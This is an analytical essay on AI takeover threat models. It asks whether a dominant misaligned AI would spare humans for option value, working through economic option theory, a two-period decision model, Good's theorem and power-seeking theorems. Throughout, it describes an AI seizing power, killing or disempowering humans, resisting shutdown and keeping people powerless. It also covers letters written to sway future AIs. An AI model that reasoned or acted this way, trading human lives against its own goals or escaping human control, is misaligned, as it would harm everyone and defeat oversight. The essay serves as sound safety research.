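# The option value of keeping humans alive for a misaligned AI

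## The situation in which the question arises

Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think that an AI far more capable than humans could take control of the world, and some think that everyone would then die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, write on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, on the present course, has a high probability of killing all humans. Fewer people have written about whether an AI that had taken power and cared nothing for humans might still have a selfish reason to leave them alive for a while. One proposed reason is option value. Killing everyone is irreversible and the AI may not yet know what it will need, so waiting keeps both options available. Even if this argument works, it concerns only the AI's own interest in having humans around, so it gives no assurance that the AI would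 treat them well.

The AI in question is misaligned, in that its goals differ from what people want in ways that matter. It is also dominant, meaning that it (or a group of AIs acting together) has taken power and humans can no longer overrule it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in autumn 2025, similarly defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour.

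The case also assumes that the AI doesn't value people for their own sake and can run its industry without them. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, points out that an AI that killed everyone too early would lose its electricity supply and stop. While the AI depends on people in this way, it has an obvious reason to keep them alive, regardless of option value. Whether it has a reason to do so is a harder question once machines can mine ore and run power stations by themselves.

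### Terminal goals and instrumental reasons

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve another goal. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014). Somebody asks it for paperclips, and its terminal goal is to make as many as it can. It has instrumental reasons to acquire steel, electricity and rockets, because they help it make more. People are not part of its goal, so it has an instrumental reason to keep a human alive or to kill them, depending on which it expects to result in more paperclips.

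An appeal to mercy would not work on an AI like this. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, a letter to an imagined AI of this kind, accepts that humans cannot change the AI's terminal objective and argues only that they would be useful in serving it. But a purely instrumental reason to keep humans alive lasts only as long as they are useful. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The horses that outlasted their economic use are around because some people enjoy having them. That enjoyment is a terminal concern for horses, and the AI has no such concern for people.

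### Why it would kill

Writers on the subject usually give three reasons why such an AI would end up killing people: humans are a threat to it, they occupy or consist of resources it can use, and its growing industry destroys the habitat they need.

The threat from humans is less obvious than it sounds, because by definition they cannot overrule a dominant AI. Turchin thinks the danger to the AI hardly exists. Before it has its own infrastructure, killing the people who keep the electricity on would kill the AI too. Once it has moved into, for example, a cloud of microscopic machines in the ocean, no human weapon can destroy it. He doubts that there is any period in between when the AI is vulnerable but able to survive without people. Soares describes a different danger, which is that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that one might be a real rival.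 He also expects that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt. Turchin's argument deals only with attacks by humans, so if a threat does outlast the takeover, it is probably the one Soares describes.

The resource motive goes back to Yudkowsky's much-repeated remark that people are made of atoms which the AI can use for something else. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have reason to burn the biosphere even though the rest of the solar system holds far more matter and energy. The AI can mine the asteroids as well, so burning the biosphere is worthwhile if it yields more energy than the process uses. (He warns that his figure is from memory, but he puts the energy from burning a square metre of biosphere at about ten times that from collecting a day's sunlight on a square metre.) Extra energy early on allows faster or earlier space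 probes, which reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

Humans could also die from loss of habitat. An AI that expands its industry at full speed may boil the oceans. If it encloses the sun in energy collectors, forming a Dyson sphere, the Earth freezes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied at length to Soares, thought the Dyson sphere much less important than the ordinary by-products of rapid industrialisation, which he expected to wreck the climate. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt also says industrial expansion would probably kill people by default, if nothing motivates the AI to prevent it.

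An AI that kills people because they are dangerous, or because their atoms are useful, has decided to kill them, and they would live if it dropped that part of its plan. Habitat loss can kill people without any such decision. A company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse kills the frogs without deciding to, unless somebody thinks of them and changes the drainage. For people to survive, the AI would likewise have to notice that its expansion was going to kill them and have some reason to care. It would then have to slow down, limit the heat, leave a gap in the collectors, or build a sealed shelter and move people inside.

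The claim in Turchin's message that "not killing humanity is just not taking any action" holds where the AI's reason for killing people would be the threat they pose or the resources it would gain. It fails where the danger is industrial expansion, because people then die unless the AI acts to protect them. An AI that wanted to keep its options open would have to devote some of its own resources to protecting people, and start before the damage was done.

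Redwood Research's notes discuss an AI that has a very slight motive to preserve humans but never gets round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and their organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work. He considers the same failure in an AI plausible but unlikely, partly because an AI in the middle of a massive industrial expansion might be better placed to attend to such priorities.

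He also counts deaths outside this case. Some AIs might actively want people dead, though he thinks this improbable and puts the chance of extinction by that route at perhaps 4 per cent. Many people might also die during the takeover itself, because killing them made it easier to win or to hold on to power, and an argument that persuades only an AI already in charge could not save them.

### Everyone, some people, or only records

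"Humanity survives" can describe very different outcomes. Everyone may live, the AI may keep only a small group of humans alive (a remnant population), or no humans may remain alive and the AI may hold only a stored record of them, such as genomes, frozen tissue, brain scans or archives. Discussions of whether an AI would "exterminate humanity" often fail to distinguish these outcomes, and readers can easily mistake an argument that a few thousand people would survive for an argument that all eight billion would.

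Vladimir Slepnev made this objection immediately when he replied to Turchin about his message in 2017. He wrote that arguments from humanity's intellectual value justify, at most, an AI keeping a handful of people as lab rats. Turchin answered that being a lab rat might feel like life in an extremely interesting and beautiful simulation, which defends the outcome but more or less concedes that only a few people would be kept. In his own text, Turchin moves between all three results. He describes a "minimal benevolence" under which nobody dies and medicine can cure every illness. When he weighs the advantages and disadvantages of keeping humans alive, he concludes only that an AI will want to keep *some* of them. Towards the end, he asks an AI that must kill everyone to freeze or scan their brains first.

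In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt distinguishes extinction from mass death. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of a takeover, as a result of it. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, and about 50 per cent of the people now living would die in expectation. Roughly half of those expected deaths come from futures in which some people survive. He describes the notes as low-effort, but the gap between the two figures is a good reason to ask whether an argument is meant to lower the chance of extinction or the expected number of deaths.

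People also disagree about whether a stored record counts as survival. Greenblatt does not count people as dead if the AI has uploaded them (scanned their brains and run the result as software), provided they consent or would accept it on reflection. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he would still say those people had died. So two people can expect much the same events but disagree about whether the AI "kills everyone".

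### Two letters to a future AI

Two documents did the most to spread the argument for delay, and both are written as messages to the AI itself. Alexey Turchin, who works at Foundation Science for Life Extension, entered the first, *Message to Any Future AI*, on 25 November 2017 for a prize in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AIs the goals their makers intend. He credits as predecessors Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 proposed deterring a rogue AI by making it doubt that its world was real, and J. Storrs Hall, who opened a book with a letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences.

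The revised version of September 2021 gives around forty reasons for sparing humanity. Turchin addresses it mainly to what he calls a "Young AI", one that has passed human level and is improving itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous stage, since the AI understands little, competes with rivals and may fear that humans will switch it off. He devotes only a small part of the text to advising the AI to put off irreversible acts, and much more to the possibility that it is living in a simulation that tests its behaviour. He presents the message as a last resort and estimates its chance of making an unsafe AI safer at around 1 per cent.

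*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller 2023), a letter published on the forum LessWrong on 18 March 2023, makes option value its first argument. It argues that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and may yet learn of a reason to want humans. It adds that an AI that has decided to kill people should at least make sure it has the technical ability to bring them back. James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote the letter with Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Alexander F. Miller, then a computer science student. The letter cites Turchin throughout.

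Chakrabarti (2025) later revised the letter, extending its plea from humans to the ecosystems they depend on. He intended the text for the training data of future AIs and called the effort probably "quixotic". The post introducing his version, *Epistle to the Successors*, described the earlier letter's talk of "killing humans" as too narrow and added totalitarian dystopias to the outcomes to avoid.

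### Why some readers distrust them

People who try to persuade a misaligned AI to spare humanity have their own survival at stake. When Turchin posted his first version on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter told him that this bias made his arguments weak evidence at best. Turchin replied that some of his arguments do not depend on his motives. For example, if he offers the AI paperclips in return for his life, his wish to live is a reason to believe he will deliver them. The commenter was not persuaded, because a desperate person may also lie about deals and choose questions in order to manipulate.

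The objection is strongest where the AI would have to take the writers' word and much weaker where it can check the reasoning itself. But an AI able to check the reasoning could presumably have found the argument without help. Turchin partly accepts this. He says that a superintelligence would reach all his conclusions unaided, but perhaps too late, and that his message is for a younger AI that might act before thinking the matter through.

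Turchin says openly that he includes weak arguments in the hope that at least one will work, so the fact that there are forty is little evidence that the case is strong. Many of them depend on the same few assumptions, such as that the AI may be in a simulation or that it should take small chances of enormous losses seriously, and would fail together if those were wrong. Human readers also have reason to trust the other arguments less because Turchin announces at one point that at least one of a list of claims about himself is true. One of these claims is that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation. He says he does this to stop anyone else from using the trick on a future AI.

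The message received some favorable attention, including in proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), and Turchin endorsed the 2023 letter as a version better suited to the general public. That letter also drew a hostile reply under nearly the same title. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons Not to Preserve* dismissed the suggestions that the AI might be in a trap or a simulation as "just religion, targeted at AI". It accepted that an AI might sensibly keep a few thousand humans for their option value, in case of some future discovery, but denied that this was a reason to keep billions.

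In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay for a contest with human judges, Miller (2023) puts humanity's chances of survival at between 10 and 40 per cent. He thinks its best chance is that even an unaligned superintelligence might see some practical benefit in preserving people. He therefore seems to have meant the letter as more than a plea.

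## What option value is and how to calculate it

Economists developed the idea of option value decades before anyone applied it to AI, mostly to decide how to use land. They have used the term in two senses. The argument about a dominant AI depends on the later sense, which dates from 1974, but the earlier one still causes confusion.

### From parks to factories

*Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (Weisbrod, 1964) discusses national parks, hospitals and urban transit. People use such services occasionally, often without knowing when they will need them, and a service that has shut down may be expensive or impossible to restart. A healthy person may want a hospital nearby in case they fall ill, but pays no fees to help keep it open. Weisbrod thought this "option demand" could justify a public subsidy where fees did not cover the costs.

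Economists then disagreed about whether option demand adds anything to the benefit people already expect from a service. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by Reiling and Anderson, reviews Cicchetti and Freeman's proof that it does and Schmalensee's challenge to that proof. Much of the dispute was about risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average payoff. By the time of Fisher's 1997 paper, *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, economists generally agreed that option value in this sense could be positive or negative.

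The later sense comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from Claude Henry, who published on the same problem that year. Suppose a planner can leave a valley wild or develop it, now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much the wild valley will be worth. The usual method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and choose the option with the larger total. But a planner who leaves the valley wild can decide again when more is known, and this method omits the value of being able to do so. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the concept that grew out of Weisbrod's work.

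Quasi-option value doesn't require risk aversion. Suppose developing the valley is worth 6, while leaving it wild will turn out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability. Wild land is then worth 5 on average, so a planner who has to decide today should develop. A planner who loses nothing by waiting to find out will keep the valley wild in the good case and develop it in the bad one, which gives 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. The extra 2 comes entirely from matching the decision to the facts, so even a planner who is indifferent to risk gains it. More generally, if waiting loses nothing, choosing after learning the facts gives an average value at least as high as choosing beforehand, which follows from Jensen's inequality.

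Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the same reasoning to business. A firm that could build a factory, but couldn't get its money back afterwards, is much like the holder of a call option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price with no duty to do so. Building the factory uses up the option. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives an example in which a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with even chances, for an average profit of 1. If the firm waits one period, it will learn which return to expect and build only in the good case, making a profit of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. The firm should therefore put off the project, even though it is profitable on average, unless it values next period's money at less than two-thirds of today's.

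For a dominant AI, killing everyone is like building the factory. It may bring a gain, the AI can't undo it, and an AI that waits can still choose whether to do it.

### Three conditions

The OECD's material on cost–benefit analysis defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when the act is irreversible, its worth is uncertain, and more information will arrive before the later decision.

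Whether human extinction is irreversible depends on the AI's abilities. If it could easily make humans again from stored genomes, it could kill everyone today and correct the mistake later. Keeping humans alive has option value only if re-creating them would be impossible or would take far more resources than sparing them.

Keeping humans alive has option value for a misaligned AI only if the AI itself is uncertain whether it will find a use for them. If it is already sure that it won't, the option is worth nothing to it, even if humans themselves are unsure.

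The third condition, which people tend to overlook, is that the AI must expect to learn something relevant before it decides again. If an AI is very unsure whether humans are useful but expects to be just as unsure next year, it would lose a year by waiting and gain nothing. This is why Miller and his co-authors, in their 2023 letter, tell the AI to expect to learn a great deal. Without that claim, their first argument would fail, however unsure the AI was.

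### A two-period model

Suppose the AI can kill everyone now or wait one period, say a year, and then decide again. Five quantities matter:

- k is what the AI gains by killing everyone, in whatever units its goal supplies (paperclips, for example).
- c is the holding cost, meaning what it gives up over the year by keeping humans alive, in materials, energy, supervision and risk.
- p is the chance that during the year it learns of a use for humans worth more than killing them. With a period of one year, this is the discovery rate.
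- V is the worth of that use, after the cost of keeping humans for it.
- d is the discount factor, or what one unit of benefit next year is worth to the AI today.

If the AI kills now, it gets k. If it waits, it pays c. A year later it either has found a use, in which case it keeps the humans and gets V, or has found none, in which case it kills them and gets k. So

value of waiting = −c + d·[p·V + (1 − p)·k]

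Waiting is the better choice when this exceeds k. Rearranging gives the rule:

wait if d·p·(V − k) > c + (1 − d)·k

The left side is the expected gain from learning. It contains V − k rather than V because an AI that keeps humans for the new use gives up the gain from killing them. The right side is the loss from waiting, which consists of the holding cost and the value lost by getting k a year late.

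Now take k = 1, V = 30, c = 0.01, d = 0.99 and a discovery rate of p = 0.001. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the figures only illustrate the rule. Killing now is worth 1. Waiting is worth −0.01 + 0.99 × (0.001 × 30 + 0.999 × 1), or about 1.009, so the AI should wait.

By contrast, an AI that had to decide today, permanently, whether to keep humans would get the 30 only if they turned out to be useful, which has a one in a thousand chance. Keeping them is therefore worth −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 30, or about 0.02. Killing them is worth fifty times as much. An AI that considered only these two choices would kill everyone immediately. By its own values, this would be a small mistake, because waiting is slightly better than either.

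Delay is the better choice because the AI loses so little by waiting. In 999 cases out of 1,000, it finds no use for humans and kills them a year later than it otherwise would have. Whether a second or third year of waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the AI still is to learn something by then.

How likely does the discovery have to be? Setting the two sides of the rule equal and solving for p gives a threshold of

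p = [c + (1 − d)·k] / [d·(V − k)]

In the example this is 0.02 divided by 28.71, or about 0.0007, which is roughly one chance in 1,400. The threshold moves a good deal when the other figures change:

| Change to the example | Smallest p at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0007 |
| The use is worth 3 instead of 30 | 0.010 |
| The holding cost is 0.1 instead of 0.01 | 0.0038 |
| The discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 0.0042 |
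| The use is worth 1,000 instead of 30 | 0.00002 |

The rule can also account for the possibility of re-creating humans. Let R be the total value the AI would give up to re-create them, including any matter and land it would have to hand back. An AI that has killed everyone and then discovers a use for humans can give up R and still get V, so it loses at most R by killing too early. Whenever R is smaller than V, R replaces V in the rule. If R is 5, the threshold in the example rises from 0.0007 to about 0.005. If R is no greater than k, waiting is not worthwhile, however likely the discovery is.

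### How large the use has to be

A use for humans can be fairly minor and still be worth thirty times the gain from killing everyone, if that gain is small. An AI that already controls every mine and power station, and that humans can't threaten, may gain very little by killing them. Settling one open question about how evolved minds work could then be worth thirty times as much. The threshold for p depends only on the ratios between k, V and c, since the units are arbitrary. If all three shrink to a hundredth of their values in the example, the threshold is still 0.0007.

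But the holding cost has to shrink along with the others, and it may not. Suppose that k falls to 0.01 and V to 0.3 while c stays at 0.01. The threshold then rises to about 0.035, fifty times what it was. This could easily happen, because c includes the resources needed to protect people from the AI's own industrial expansion, which may be large even if the AI has almost nothing to gain from killing them. Arguments that the AI would barely benefit from our deaths are therefore evidence about k but not about c.

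### Two ways to measure the same option

The economists' two measures of option value give different numbers here. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is what the AI gains from learning, given that it is going to wait anyway. As long as p is too low to justify keeping humans without further evidence, this equals d·p·(V − k), or about 0.029 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much better off the AI is for being able to wait, compared with having to choose today between killing everyone and never doing so. That is 1.009 − 1, or about 0.009. It is lower by 0.02 because it subtracts what the AI loses by waiting.

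Fisher argued that the two were formally equivalent. Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they differ, and he works out the exact relationship. The difference matters for the argument about AI because showing that living humans have some option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, which is fairly easy, doesn't show that the AI should wait. If the holding cost in the example rises to 0.05, the quasi-option value is still 0.029, but waiting now loses the AI 0.06, so it should kill at once.

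### Other reasons to keep humans

An AI could have several other reasons to keep humans alive that are easy to mistake for option value. The simplest is that humans are useful now, for example because the AI still depends on them for electricity. In that case the AI already knows why it needs them and has nothing to find out. Option value could remain even after machines took over the work.

Insurance is closer, because it also involves an uncertain future. The AI might keep a few thousand people who could restart its machines if a solar storm destroyed its electronics. It knows exactly what they are for, but not whether the storm will come. If the danger is serious enough, the AI would be willing to commit today to keeping them for good. In the worked example, by contrast, such a commitment was worth only 0.02, and nearly all the value of waiting came from the AI's freedom to kill the humans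 later.

Risk aversion can count against waiting. In the example, an AI that waits gets 0.98 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 29.69 in the remaining one, which averages more than the 1 it could have had for certain. But even with the moderate risk aversion that economists often assume (logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of the payoff is worth the same amount), it would kill everyone and take the certain 1. Risk aversion would favour waiting if the undiscovered use of humans was to avert some disaster. The model leaves out risk aversion by assuming that the AI cares only about the average payoff, as one that simply wants as many paperclips as possible would.

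Another common argument is that humans would cost the AI next to nothing. Perhaps so, but an AI with no use for humans and no hope of finding one still does better without them. Set both c and p to zero in the example: waiting is worth 0.99 and killing is worth 1. A low holding cost reduces the benefit that humans must offer, without supplying any of it. (For an AI that cared even slightly about people, the low cost might be enough by itself.)

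Critics of the letters to future AIs often compare them to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite loss. With the figures above, the option value argument works only if the AI thinks the chance is at least 0.0007. The AI can also see how things turn out before it chooses, which Pascal's gambler cannot do.

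The difference becomes hard to see if V is enormous. With V at a billion, the threshold falls to about two in a hundred billion, and it is hard to believe that any human or machine could tell whether a chance that small was above or below it. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined prize, so the objection to Pascal applies here too.

### Good's theorem

The option value argument is closely related to a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why we should prefer to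 bet on a probability based on a lot of evidence rather than one based on a little, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931.

*Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), lecture slides from SIPTA, a society that studies imprecise probability, presents the result as advice about when to decide. It is strictly better to postpone a final decision if you can first observe a free experiment that might change your mind.

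The proof compares an agent who decides before looking with one who looks first. The first has to pick one act whatever the observation would have shown, while the second can pick the best act for each possible result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well overall. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that the informed decision is strictly better whenever the information has any chance of affecting what the agent does.

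*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the classical reason why looking can't hurt, which is that an agent free to ignore what it learns is never worse off for having learned it. In the two-period model, this applies when waiting loses nothing (c = 0 and d = 1). In the example, waiting is then worth 1.029 and killing now is worth 1. The gain is p·(V − k), which is positive whenever there is any chance of finding a use worth more than k.

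Good's result assumes, among other things, that the information is free. Ahmed and Salow point out that this rules out costs in time and lost opportunities as well as in money. A year of waiting is therefore free only if the AI loses nothing by getting k late.

Looking must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to use the match, Costello says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. Similarly, a year's delay would change the AI's situation if it left the AI less able to kill humans afterwards, perhaps because they had used the time to build a rival. The model can still include this danger in c, but waiting is then no longer free.

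The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how it will behave after it has looked. The agent must be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability and then choose the act that its present goals favour. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this condition as "dynamic consistency". An AI that expects its goals to change, or expects to hand power to a successor, may not be able to count on meeting it. The paper also lists some technical requirements on the agent's probabilities, and the requirement that the agent's acts not alter how likely the different states of the world are. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the world is like.

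Even when every other assumption holds, a dominant AI would probably have to give something up to get information. Good proved that the expected gain from looking is never negative, but he didn't show that it is large, and the AI has to weigh it against what it loses by waiting. In the example, it loses 0.02 by waiting a year. An AI that put the chance of discovery at one in 10,000 would expect to gain only about 0.003, which is less than that loss, so it could accept Good's theorem and still kill everyone immediately.

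## Whether keeping options open favours sparing humans

People often make the case for delay in a more general form than the two-period model, without estimating how likely or how valuable any discovery is:

1. The AI does not yet know everything it will need.
2. An agent that does not know what it will need should keep its options open.
3. Killing all humans closes options, and sparing them does not.

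If all this is right, the AI should spare humans, at least for now. Hardly anyone would claim that a new superintelligence already knows everything it will need, and keeping options open is sensible if it has no downside. But the argument also assumes that only killing humans closes options, which is doubtful because sparing them may close options too.

Turchin defends that claim against a standard objection to Pascal's wager, that far-fetched possibilities cancel out. There may be a tiny chance that killing humans would be a disaster for the AI, but there is also a tiny chance that sparing them would be, because they might rebel. Turchin answers that the choices are not symmetrical. An AI that spares humans can still kill them if it later finds a reason to, but it cannot undo killing them, which he reckons would lose it half of its possible futures.

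He also concludes that, because the AI's opinion of how useful humans are will probably change as it learns, it should postpone all irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe, "whatever comes first". Self-improvement might take only a few years, while exploring the universe would take billions. The rule is also too broad as it stands. Burning fuel is irreversible, and so is letting sunlight escape into space, so an AI could not follow the rule without deciding which irreversible acts matter.

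Turchin also argues that the decision itself takes a lot of computation. To work out whether killing humans is wise, the AI might have to model other AIs and estimate the chance that it is in a simulation. If it spares humans, it can leave these questions until it has a galaxy's worth of computers. This argument is reasonable if sparing humans uses fewer resources than answering the questions now. But the AI could also skip the questions by killing everyone and accepting the risk that this is a mistake.

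In a more ambitious version of the argument, optionality, meaning the range of futures an agent can still reach, is a convergent instrumental goal. Such a goal helps with almost any final goal, as money does for people. An AI would then want to keep many futures within reach if it expected to last a very long time, could rewrite itself and couldn't foresee what would matter. It would have reason to keep humans as a source of novelty, because they come up with inventions, art and ways of living that it might not have thought of and might later find useful. That reason would lapse if humans began to close off more futures than they opened.

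Novelty alone gives the AI little reason to spare humans. A random number generator can produce any amount of novelty, nearly all of it worthless to a paperclip maximizer. The AI would need some reason to think that human novelty was more likely to help it than whatever it could generate itself. It would also need a way to measure optionality, which this version of the argument does not provide.

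### Waiting closes options too

Turchin's asymmetry would hold exactly if nothing else changed in the meantime. The AI could then spare everyone today, kill them tomorrow, and still do anything it could have done after killing them today, so sparing them could only add to its options.

But some options expire. If the AI leaves sunlight and land to humans this year, it can take the land next year, but it can't recover this year's sunlight. If protecting the Earth slows down its space probes, some distant galaxies will be permanently out of reach. An AI that waits can still kill everyone later, but it will have lost some resources it could have had by doing so earlier.

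Humans might also use the time to build the rival AI that Soares warns of. If the rival won, the first AI could lose nearly everything, including the ability to kill humans later that Turchin's argument relies on.

Killing humans and sparing them both close some options permanently. Killing them rules out every future that contains humans, unless the AI can re-create them, and sparing them rules out some futures in which the AI has more energy, more galaxies or no rival. An AI told only to keep its options open would therefore not know which to choose.

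### Counting options and weighing them

The AI cannot settle the matter by counting futures, as Turchin does when he says that killing humans loses half of them, because the count depends on how finely one describes the futures. Sparing humans keeps an astronomical number of futures open if every possible arrangement of eight billion people counts separately, but clearing the land they occupy also opens up an astronomical number if every possible arrangement of factories on it counts separately. A paperclip maximizer would not care about most of these differences, because two futures with the same number of paperclips are equally good to it.

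What matters to the AI is how good its best available option is likely to be. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in this way. In their model the agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function, which represents its goal, gives each state a number. The power of a state is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there if it acted perfectly:

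POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, γ is the discount factor (d in the two-period model), and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front puts the result on a per-step scale.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. One that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, and with three to choose from it can expect 3/4. In general, n options give n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before. If an agent with a million options loses half of them, its expected reward per step falls by only about one millionth. On these assumptions, an AI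 with the resources of a solar system could lose half of its options with almost no drop in expected reward.

The result is very different if a few options are worth far more than all the rest. If the distribution is so heavy-tailed that an agent needs four times as many options to double the expected worth of the best one, losing half of its options at random reduces that expected worth by about 29 per cent. Whether the loss matters therefore depends on how likely the lost futures are to include something exceptional. For an AI deciding whether to kill humans, this means the answer depends on the chance and worth of a discovery, as in the two-period model, which the general argument was meant to avoid relying on.

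Turner and colleagues also show that counting reachable states can mismeasure an agent's control. An older measure, empowerment, is in simple cases the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. They give two environments with the same empowerment, although the agent can pursue an early reward and a late reward independently in only one of them.

They also argue that an agent gains little from options it can't find. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, but it would be odd to say that they had the power to win. They describe a state from which two actions, out of an unimaginably large number, lead somewhere special. A perfect agent gains from being in that state, but one that has to find those actions by trial and error gains almost nothing. Similarly, an undiscovered use for humans adds to the AI's options only if the AI has a realistic chance of finding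 it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The same paper contains theorems that people might cite in favour of sparing humans. For example, an agent might face a fork where everything it could do by going left has a counterpart on the right, and the right also has some extra possibilities. Swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts turns any goal for which left is strictly better into one for which right is strictly better. So among all the ways of rearranging a goal's rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left. In this sense, keeping options open "tends to" be optimal.

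A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so delays don't matter to them. When such an agent has to choose between two separate sets of possible end states, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, it tends to end up in the larger.

Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would strictly reduce what the robot could do afterwards. There are several problems with extending this reasoning from the vase to humanity.

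The matching has to include timing, unless the agent is indifferent to delay. A future in which the AI gets a galaxy after a century of protecting humans does not match one in which it gets the galaxy at once. The paper gives an example of this sort of problem. An agent can take a route with a power of 3/4, which leaves three end states available, or a more direct route with a power of 2/3, which leaves only two of them. The more open route is best for just a third of goals, because it is a detour for the others. Sparing humans and killing them later would also be a detour for an AI that turned out to have no use for them.

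More importantly, the agent in the theorems knows its goal and its environment, and acts perfectly. We are the ones who are uncertain, because we are predicting what it will do without knowing its goal. We should expect it to go where there are more options, because its favourite state is more likely to be there. But if its favourite state is down the other path, it will take that path, and the theorems give it no reason to hesitate. They therefore don't support the claim that an AI unsure of what it will need should keep its options open for its own protection. Good's theorem comes much closer to supporting that claim.

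Researchers usually cite this mathematics as a reason to expect AI to act against humans. An agent that has been switched off can do nothing further, so for most goals the optimal policy avoids being switched off. If humans might switch the agent off, it has a reason to stop them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care a lot about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. But they say they do not yet formally understand when this would disempower other agents, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to agents that are not quite optimal, as long as their shortfall is small compared with the difference in power between the states.

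The prediction about disempowerment and the vase example are compatible, because both concern only the AI's options, not those of humans. People who can interfere reduce those options, while people who are alive but can't interfere may add slightly to them, like an unbroken vase. So if the mathematics gives the AI any reason to keep humans, it is a reason to keep them powerless.

### Restraint that designers add

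Some researchers have tried changing an AI's reward so that it avoids destroying options. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. The agent loses points for every state that is harder to reach than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase is penalised because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. The basic form of the penalty gives every state equal weight, so it has the counting problem described above.

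Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli's attainable utility preservation uses a set of extra goals instead. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after taking the action and after doing nothing. Its score for the action is roughly

reward − λ × (average change in its ability to achieve the extra goals)

where λ is a number that the designers choose. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from acquiring power.

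Either penalty gives a robot a reason to leave the vase alone, even if the robot is certain it will never need the vase. This reason is much stronger than option value, which gives an agent no reason to preserve things it is sure are useless. But designers have to add the penalty and make it large enough to matter. An AI that has already taken over the world wasn't restrained by a penalty on gaining power, so it would be optimistic to assume that a similar penalty would stop it from killing people.

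Designers can also put the restraint outside the AI. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising AI agents, developers label actions in advance as always irreversible (uploading a file), never irreversible (scrolling a page) or possibly irreversible (clicking a button). The system asks the user to approve any action in the first category and has a language model judge those in the third. This works only while the agent can't get around the system, and a dominant AI would have nobody above it to refuse permission.

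### How AI agents treat irreversible actions

Current AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, already face small versions of the problem when they cancel bookings, delete folders or send money. Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian point out in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) that an irreversible action early in a task limits the corrections available later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. If capable agents naturally grew cautious about such actions when they were unsure, that would be weak evidence that a much more powerful AI might too.

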